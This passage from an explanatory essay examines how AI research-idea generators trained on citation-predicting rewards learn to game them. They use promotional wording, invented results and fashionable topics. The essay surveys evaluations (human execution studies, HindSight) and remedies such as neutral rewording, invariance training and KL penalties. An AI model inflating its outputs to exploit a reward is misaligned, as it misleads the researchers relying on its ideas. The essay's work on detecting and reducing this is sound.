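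Changes to the plans explain little of this. Participants could adjust datasets and other experimental details but not the core method. They replaced planned human evaluations with automatic ones in six projects based on AI ideas and in none based on human ideas. One of those six ideas had excited its first reviewers largely because the plan included ratings by native speakers. When Si and colleagues excluded all six projects, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores. Participants also spent fewer hours carrying out AI ideas (94 against 113), which may have hurt the results slightly, although reviewers rated the code quality equally.

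Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that the method would work. Those who reviewed the papers could see whether it had, and they noticed missing baselines and heavy computing requirements that the proposal reviewers had overlooked. So the drop measures how much experts overrated untested ideas, and persuasive wording is only one possible reason they did. The study also covers only prompting methods, which were practical to try within three months.

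This evidence applies only indirectly to citation-trained generators, because the Claude system wasn't trained on citations. Still, experts reading AI proposals overrated their effectiveness by nearly two points out of ten. Three language models that vote for a trained generator's proposals after reading only the abstracts could be making the same mistake.

### Comparing ideas with later papers

An easier test is to check whether other researchers later published something similar. Jiang (2026), in *HindSight*, had a language model generate 200 ideas on ten AI topics. For half of them, the system first retrieved papers from before June 2023 to work from, and for the rest it received only the topic. Jiang then searched 27,589 papers from the following 30 months for close matches.

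The search converts each idea and each paper's title and abstract into an embedding, then keeps papers with a similarity of at least 0.96. Each matching paper gets the score

$$h = 0.6\,\hat c + 0.4\,v,$$

where $\hat c$ is its citation count rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $v$ is 1 if it appeared at a leading conference and 0 otherwise. An idea gets the score of its best match, or zero if it has none.

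Ideas based on retrieved papers had an average HindSight score of 0.297, compared with 0.119 for the others. A language model gave the two groups nearly the same ratings overall (7.44 and 7.40 out of ten). Among the retrieval-based ideas, those rated more novel tended to have lower HindSight scores (a rank correlation of −0.29). The correlation for the other ideas was weaker and not significant.

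Jiang calls an idea "overhyped" if the language model rated it above the median but its HindSight score was low. By this definition, 26% of the retrieval-based ideas and 34% of the others were overhyped. In one example, a game-theoretic framework for aligning several AI agents was rated 8.0 out of ten but matched no paper. A more specific idea about making diffusion models more efficient was rated 7.33 and matched a paper with 53 citations. Jiang warns that training generators to maximize such ratings could produce ideas that sound impressive but are empty.

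HindSight's scores reflect citations less than the formula suggests. The median retrieval-based idea scored 0.403. A conference paper gets 0.4 before its citations are counted, so the typical score probably means that the idea resembled at least one conference paper, with citations adding almost nothing. Citation counts are scaled by that of the most-cited paper in the collection, which leaves most other papers close to zero.

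The language model may also have been trained on papers from the test period. Its training data runs to December 2023, six months into the period it was supposed to predict. Jiang treats those six months as a safety margin, but the training data should end before the test period begins. One of the successes matched IP-Adapter, an image-generation method published in August 2023, which may have been in the training data. Both groups of ideas came from the same model, so the overlap doesn't obviously explain the difference between them, but it makes the successful predictions less impressive.

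A match also shows only that two texts are similar. An idea can resemble a paper on the same topic while proposing a method that wouldn't work, and ideas in crowded fields have more papers to match. Jiang acknowledges that the test may undervalue unusual ideas and that a score of zero may mean only that nobody has tried the idea yet.

HindSight would need a stricter cutoff to test a citation-trained generator. The test papers would have to be newer than all the data used to train the generator and the reward model, including the citation counts used as labels. Otherwise the reward model could pass the generator information about which topics had already become popular.

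### Checking a trained generator

A builder could take 200 new prompts and collect two ideas for each, one from the trained generator and one from the untrained version. A model that had no part in the training would then rewrite all 400 ideas in the same plain style and at similar length, without promotional words or names for methods. Someone would have to check that the rewriting hadn't added or removed technical content, because the model may make a vague idea more specific.

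An independent predictor then compares each pair before and after rewriting. If the trained version wins 80% of the original comparisons but 60% of the rewritten ones, its odds of winning have fallen from 4 to 1.5, so much of its advantage depended on wording. The remaining advantage could come from better ideas, but also from more fashionable topics or plausible details that don't improve the idea.

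The builder should next remove every claim that the generator could not support, again from both versions. A claim that a method beat its rivals can become a plan to compare them. "This design preserves precision" can become "this design is intended to preserve precision". Doing this separately from the rewriting shows how much of the advantage came from invented results.

Experts then judge the cleaned pairs without knowing which generator wrote which idea. They should answer separately whether the method would work, whether it is new and whether they expect it to be cited, since an idea can do well on one question and badly on another. If experts truly prefer the trained version's idea 60% of the time, about 200 pairs give a good chance of distinguishing that rate from 50%. They should also note contradictions like the one in the proposal on tools.

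Si and colleagues' results show why expert reading can't be the last step. The builder should pick a random sample of ideas from both generators and have researchers carry them out, with blinded reviewers rating the results. Choosing only the ideas that experts liked would leave the generators' typical quality unknown. At Si and colleagues' rates of $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, a project of average length costs about $2,660, and 43 of them cost about $114,000 before computing and reviews. Two versions of one generator may differ less than human and AI ideas did, and the test would then need more projects. Coding agents could reduce the cost, but a builder would have to verify their work. Si and colleagues considered them too unreliable for open-ended research in 2025, though agents have improved since.

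Neither Tong and colleagues nor Kale and colleagues report doing any of this with their trained generators. Si and colleagues had participants carry out ideas, and Jiang compared ideas with later papers, but those ideas came from models without citation training.

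## Reducing the reward for wording

If a generator's score has risen mainly because of its wording, its builder can try to reduce how much wording affects the score. The remedies range from asking writers for restraint, which is the easiest, to training on something other than citations, which is the hardest. Each leaves some cue that a generator could exploit.

### Asking writers not to exaggerate

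NAIP, the predictor from Zhao and colleagues, has an online demo that scores any title and abstract. The demo page, *Predict Impact & Quality of Newborn Papers*, includes a request not to embellish the text. The full wording appears in a user's copy of the demo, *Predict Academic Impact of Newly Published Paper!*: "Please refrain from deliberately embellishing the title and abstract to boost scores". The copy also states that a paper counts as impactful if it scores above 0.65. An author whose paper scores 0.63 may be tempted to embellish the wording, but may also refrain out of honesty or to avoid embarrassment.

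The request doesn't affect a generator in training, because it isn't part of the reward. If an embellished idea scores higher than a plain one, training makes embellishment more likely. Putting the request in the generator's prompt doesn't solve this. The generator that Kale and colleagues trained used several expressions that its prompt had banned, and their reward didn't penalize this.

A builder can enforce such a ban by giving zero reward to any idea that contains a listed expression. This takes almost no effort, but it covers only the expressions on the list. Another of Kale's samples includes the phrase "three innovative components", and "innovative" wasn't on the list. A long list also penalizes legitimate uses, such as "statistically significant".

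### Changing what the predictor reads

To keep their reward model from relying on how results are worded and how popular a topic is, Kale and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini read each paper and write two paragraphs. One states the research goal in four to six sentences, and the other explains the method in eight to twelve. The prompt excludes results, comparisons with earlier work, claimed benefits and, where possible, the names authors give their methods. Kale and colleagues chose it from seven candidates after human evaluators and a language model compared the outputs for 15 papers. They estimate the cost at $75 for 100,000 papers.

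No second reward model was trained on the original abstracts, so how much the extraction helped is unknown. A simple word-count model given only the extracted idea picked the right citation level 35.6% of the time, compared with about 20% for guessing, so the extracted text must still contain useful cues from topic and vocabulary.

Some promotional claims probably survive extraction too. After supervised training on the extractions, Kale's generator produced one sample idea describing a framework that "demonstrates a comprehensive enhancement". It most likely picked up such phrases from the extractions, though it could have learned them elsewhere. Kale and colleagues acknowledge that extraction can also lose technical detail or introduce errors. GPT-4o-mini's own style is less of a problem, because it is much the same for highly cited and uncited papers.

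A bigger weakness is that they filtered only the published papers. During reinforcement learning, the reward model receives the generator's ideas as written, including any claims of success. The obvious fix is to run the same extractor on every generated idea before scoring it. One pass through Kale's 35,000 training goals, with four ideas each, produces 140,000 ideas. Running the extractor on all of them would cost about $46 at the prices Kale and colleagues give, assuming 1,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens per idea and no batch discount. It would also slow training, because every update would have to wait for the extractor.

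Gu and colleagues' neutral rewording, mentioned earlier, works at the same point. A rewording model can easily remove "unprecedented", but it will probably keep an invented module or a fashionable keyword because both look like content.

A builder ranking published papers could replace claims about results with facts from the full text. Zhao and colleagues added such facts to the title and abstract, including whether a paper released a dataset and whether it achieved state-of-the-art performance. Together, the additions reduced the mean absolute error only from 0.216 to 0.209, and adding only the fact about state-of-the-art performance reduced it to 0.215. Zhao and colleagues suggest that abstracts usually contain this information already. If so, a builder could remove the claims and keep the facts without losing much accuracy. This wouldn't work for proposed ideas, which have no results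 to check.

Tong and colleagues suggest giving their judge more of each paper, such as the related work section. This might improve its accuracy, but the judge would also learn from more of the authors' persuasive writing.

### Changing the training examples

A builder can also teach the predictor that wording doesn't matter, by training it on two versions of the same abstract. Suppose a paper with 40 citations has this pair:

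| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Plain | We describe a coating that reduces ice on power lines. In a winter trial on 12 lines, ice weighed 30% less than on untreated lines. |
| Promotional | We unveil a remarkable coating that dramatically reduces ice on power lines. In a landmark winter trial on 12 lines, ice weighed a striking 30% less than on untreated lines. |

Both versions get the same label, $y = \ln 41 = 3.71$. If the predictor's scores for them are $f_1$ and $f_2$, with mean $m$ and difference $d$, the average squared error is

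$$\frac{(f_1-y)^2 + (f_2-y)^2}{2} = (m-y)^2 + \frac{d^2}{4}.$$

So giving both versions the same label already penalizes a difference between their scores. To penalize it more heavily, the builder adds a separate term:

$$L = \frac{(f_1-y)^2 + (f_2-y)^2}{2} + \lambda\,(f_1-f_2)^2.$$

Suppose the plain version scores 3.40 and the promotional one 3.60. The average squared error is 0.054, of which only 0.01 comes from the difference between the versions. With $\lambda = 5$, the extra term adds 0.20, which is most of the loss for this paper. A predictor could make that term zero by giving every abstract the same score, but the citation errors would then be large. The builder has to choose a $\lambda$ that removes most of the response to wording while keeping the predictor sensitive to other differences between abstracts. One check is to weaken a result, for example by changing 30% to 3%, and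 confirm that the score still falls.

A pairwise judge like Tong's has no separate scores to compare, but its builder can instead randomly choose a plain or promotional version of each paper every time the paper appears in training. The winner is then no more likely than the loser to have promotional wording, so the judge can't use that wording to predict the label.

Image-recognition developers have long used the same method, training on rotated or recoloured copies of a picture so that a model learns to ignore rotation and colour. Neither Tong nor Kale reports trying it with abstracts, so a builder would need to repeat the edit test afterwards to see whether it worked. At Kale's batch prices, writing both versions of 100,000 abstracts would cost roughly $23, assuming 600 tokens in and 600 out for each paper. Checking a sample by hand for altered facts would take much longer than generating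 the versions.

This method protects only against the kinds of edits in the training pairs. A predictor trained on the example above might still favour catchy names, because neither version has one. As in the edit test, the same model should write both versions.

#### Matching and balancing real papers

Builders who don't want to train on synthetic text can choose pairs of real papers whose abstracts have similar length and tone. The predictor can't learn from these pairs that longer or more promotional abstracts get more citations. But if the underlying language model already has a bias toward polished abstracts, training on matched pairs does nothing to reduce it.

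Balancing the pairs reduces the reward for promotional wording. Suppose that in 10,000 pairs the more promotional abstract wins 5,300 times and loses 4,700 times. Dropping 600 of the wins at random, or 6% of the data, leaves 4,700 of each, so a judge that always picks the more promotional abstract is right only half the time. Balancing can overcorrect if promotional papers also tend to have better results. They would win only half of the balanced pairs despite those results, so the judge may learn to penalize promotional wording.

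Matching on several properties at once discards much more data. When Tong and colleagues matched papers by topic for one of their tests, a pool of 8,830 pairs yielded only 245 new ones. A builder who starts with enough papers can tolerate some of this loss. Tong's 30-billion-parameter judge scored 82.7% on computer science papers when trained on computer science pairs alone (75,530 pairs, about a tenth of the full training set), and 83.5% when trained on all the fields.

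The best training data for a reward model that scores an idea generator's output would be sets of ideas for the same research goal, because the model has to compare such ideas. Neither group's training data includes such sets. Someone building a reward model could group papers that use the same benchmark or cite the same open problem. Differences in topic popularity would then mostly cancel out, but the wording of the abstracts would still differ, and such sets of papers exist mainly for popular problems.

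### Adjusting the reward

Some repairs leave the predictor alone and change how its score becomes a reward. The simplest is to subtract the part that length and style explain:

$$r' = r - b_L L - b_H H,$$

where $r$ is the predictor's score, $L$ the number of words and $H$ the number of promotional words. Suppose each word is worth 0.002 and each promotional word 0.04. An idea with 220 words, 7 of them promotional, and a score of 2.60 drops to 1.88. One with 180 words, 2 of them promotional, and a score of 2.50 drops to 2.06 and overtakes it. The subtraction costs almost no computing, but it has to come before GRPO normalizes the rewards within each group.

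The difficulty is choosing $b_L$ and $b_H$. A regression on the untrained generator's ideas would be easy to run, but longer ideas may score higher because they explain more, and subtracting the whole association would then penalize useful detail. Edit tests give a better estimate because they change the wording while keeping the idea fixed. With either method, the builder has to repeat the estimate during training, since a bonus estimated from ideas with two to seven promotional words may be wrong for an idea with twenty. The generator can still raise its reward through features that the builder doesn't count.

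Another option is to combine several predictors. Suppose three predictors give one idea scores of 2.9, 2.3 and 2.2, and another idea 2.5, 2.5 and 2.4. The averages are equal, but a builder who uses the minimum would reward the second idea more, because its lowest score is 2.4 rather than 2.2. Using the minimum helps avoid rewarding a phrase that raises only one predictor's score.

It gives little protection if all the predictors like the phrase. If $\sigma_c^2$ is the variance of the error they share and $\sigma_u^2$ that of each one's own independent error, the average of $k$ predictors has an error variance of

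$$\sigma_c^2 + \frac{\sigma_u^2}{k}.$$

Adding predictors reduces only the second term. Three models trained on the same abstracts and citation counts would probably reward mostly the same wording. A more useful combination would include a model that takes extracted ideas as input or one trained on a different target. Each added predictor also requires more computation. Using three judges in Tong's round robin would require 336,000 comparisons instead of 112,000.

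### Limiting drift and stopping early

The penalty that both groups place on drift from the starting model is a KL penalty (short for Kullback–Leibler). Training then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right],$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the current model writes the text $y$, $\pi_0(y)$ is the same probability for the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Kale and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.01 for their generator, ten times the 0.001 that Tong and colleagues used for theirs.

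Neither value is large enough to stop a generator from adopting a phrase that raises its reward. Suppose the starting model uses the phrase in one idea out of ten. If the trained model always uses it and otherwise writes as before, the expected logarithm is $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$. The penalty is then 0.023 in Kale's system and 0.0023 in Tong's, while GRPO scales the rewards in each group to a standard deviation of one. In the earlier round-robin example, where a judge slightly preferred named methods, a catchy name was worth about 0.3.

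The penalty also applies to changes in substance, and it is larger for rarer ones. If the starting model proposes a certain kind of idea once in a thousand attempts, always proposing it incurs a penalty of $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$ times $\beta$, three times the penalty for the phrase. A stronger penalty would therefore discourage unusual ideas more than common phrases.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, adding a KL penalty brought no measurable improvement in true quality at a given distance from the starting model. It worked much like stopping early, though they caution that this may depend on the training settings. Stopping early is simpler, but the builder needs something other than the reward to decide when. One possibility is to save the generator at intervals and compare its ideas with the untrained version's, both as written and after neutral rewording. The results might look like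 this (the figures are invented):

| Training completed | Wins as written | Wins after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 62% | 58% |
| 50% | 71% | 64% |
| 75% | 78% | 64% |
| 100% | 83% | 60% |

In this case, the builder should keep the halfway version, since later gains disappear when the wording is neutral. With 1,000 prompts, each percentage has a margin of error of about three points, so a smaller test could easily miss the decline. Some of the halfway version's wins may still come from fashionable topics.

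#### Separate data

Kale and colleagues use different papers for the reward model and the generator. Tong's system makes a similar split by date, with the judge's training pairs ending in 2024 and the generator's seed papers coming from 2025. Both splits guard against memorization, but not against a general preference for certain wording.

A builder could also train a second predictor on papers not used to train the first, and use it only to monitor the generator. If the reward keeps rising while the second predictor's scores level off, the generator has probably found quirks of the first. This check would miss a preference for wording that both predictors learned from the literature. Splitting the data leaves each model with less to learn from.

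### Predicting something other than citations

If citations themselves reward wording, a developer can train a predictor on a different outcome. In machine learning, peer-review scores are the easiest to obtain. *NAIPv2* (Zhao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses them to train a predictor of paper quality, which is now the default model in the NAIP demo.

Reviewing standards differ between fields and change from year to year, so *NAIPv2* learns to rank papers only against others from the same field and year. It also accounts for each reviewer's confidence. If a hesitant reviewer (confidence 2) gives a paper 8 and a confident one (confidence 4) gives it 4, the plain average is 6, while a simple average weighted by confidence is 5.3. The word "debiased" in the paper's subtitle refers to these corrections, which concern how reviewers score rather than how authors write.

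*From Isolated Scoring to Collaborative Ranking* (2026) describes another system trained on review scores. It learns from pairs of papers whose average scores differ by more than a threshold. A language model first reads the titles and abstracts and writes out reasons for preferring one paper. The system learns to imitate this reasoning, and then improves through a form of GRPO that rewards correct choices.

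A model that receives only the abstract has to guess the reviewers' verdict from its wording and topic, even though an exciting abstract should influence reviewers less than it influences someone skimming search results. The model may learn to favour features common in the abstracts of well-reviewed papers, such as mentions of extensive experiments or theoretical guarantees, which a generator can include without running experiments or proving anything. Training on review outcomes instead of citations may also matter less than it seems, since Tong's citation-trained judge already predicted the clearest review outcomes well.

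According to the NAIP demo, normalized *NAIPv2* scores may not be comparable across fields. With *NAIPv2* as its reward, a generator that can change the subject, like Tong's, might also learn to move to whichever field gets higher scores.

Kale and colleagues suggest reproducibility, software adoption, clinical relevance and long-term social benefit as future targets. Training a predictor on whether other teams could replicate a result would discourage exaggerated findings, but few papers have had a replication attempt. The predictor might also learn that studies of familiar effects with large samples replicate best, and a generator would then propose safe variations on known work. Software download counts are plentiful, but they favour tools that are easy to install or come from well-known companies, and they would exclude most theoretical work.

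The most direct label is the outcome of running the experiment. Wording can't change whether a method beats a baseline, although the predictor would still have to estimate the outcome from a written description. At the roughly $2,660 per project estimated earlier from Si and colleagues' pay rates, 1,000 labels would cost about $2.7 million. This label is also biased towards ideas that show a gain within weeks on an available benchmark. If the generator chooses the baselines, it could learn to pick weak ones.

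### Accuracy on real citations

If wording affects citations, most of these repairs will make the predictor less accurate. The loss may be small. In Stavrova and colleagues' data, promotional words alone accounted for about 1.5% of the variation in yearly citations. If a predictor's correlation with citations is 0.60, it explains 36% of the variation, and losing 1.5 percentage points would lower the correlation to about 0.59. The loss could be larger if other aspects of wording also affect citations, or if the repairs accidentally remove useful information about substance.

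A librarian or publisher who wants to know which papers will be cited has reason not to adjust the predictor if doing so causes even a small loss of accuracy. A developer training an idea generator wants to know which research is worth doing, so the word "remarkable" should not raise the reward, even if it would bring in real citations. The developer can keep both predictors, using the original for forecasts and the adjusted one for rewards.

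Even someone who cares only about citations has little reason to reward a proposal's wording. Whoever carries out the idea will write a new abstract after getting the results, and readers will decide whether to cite the paper without seeing the generator's version.
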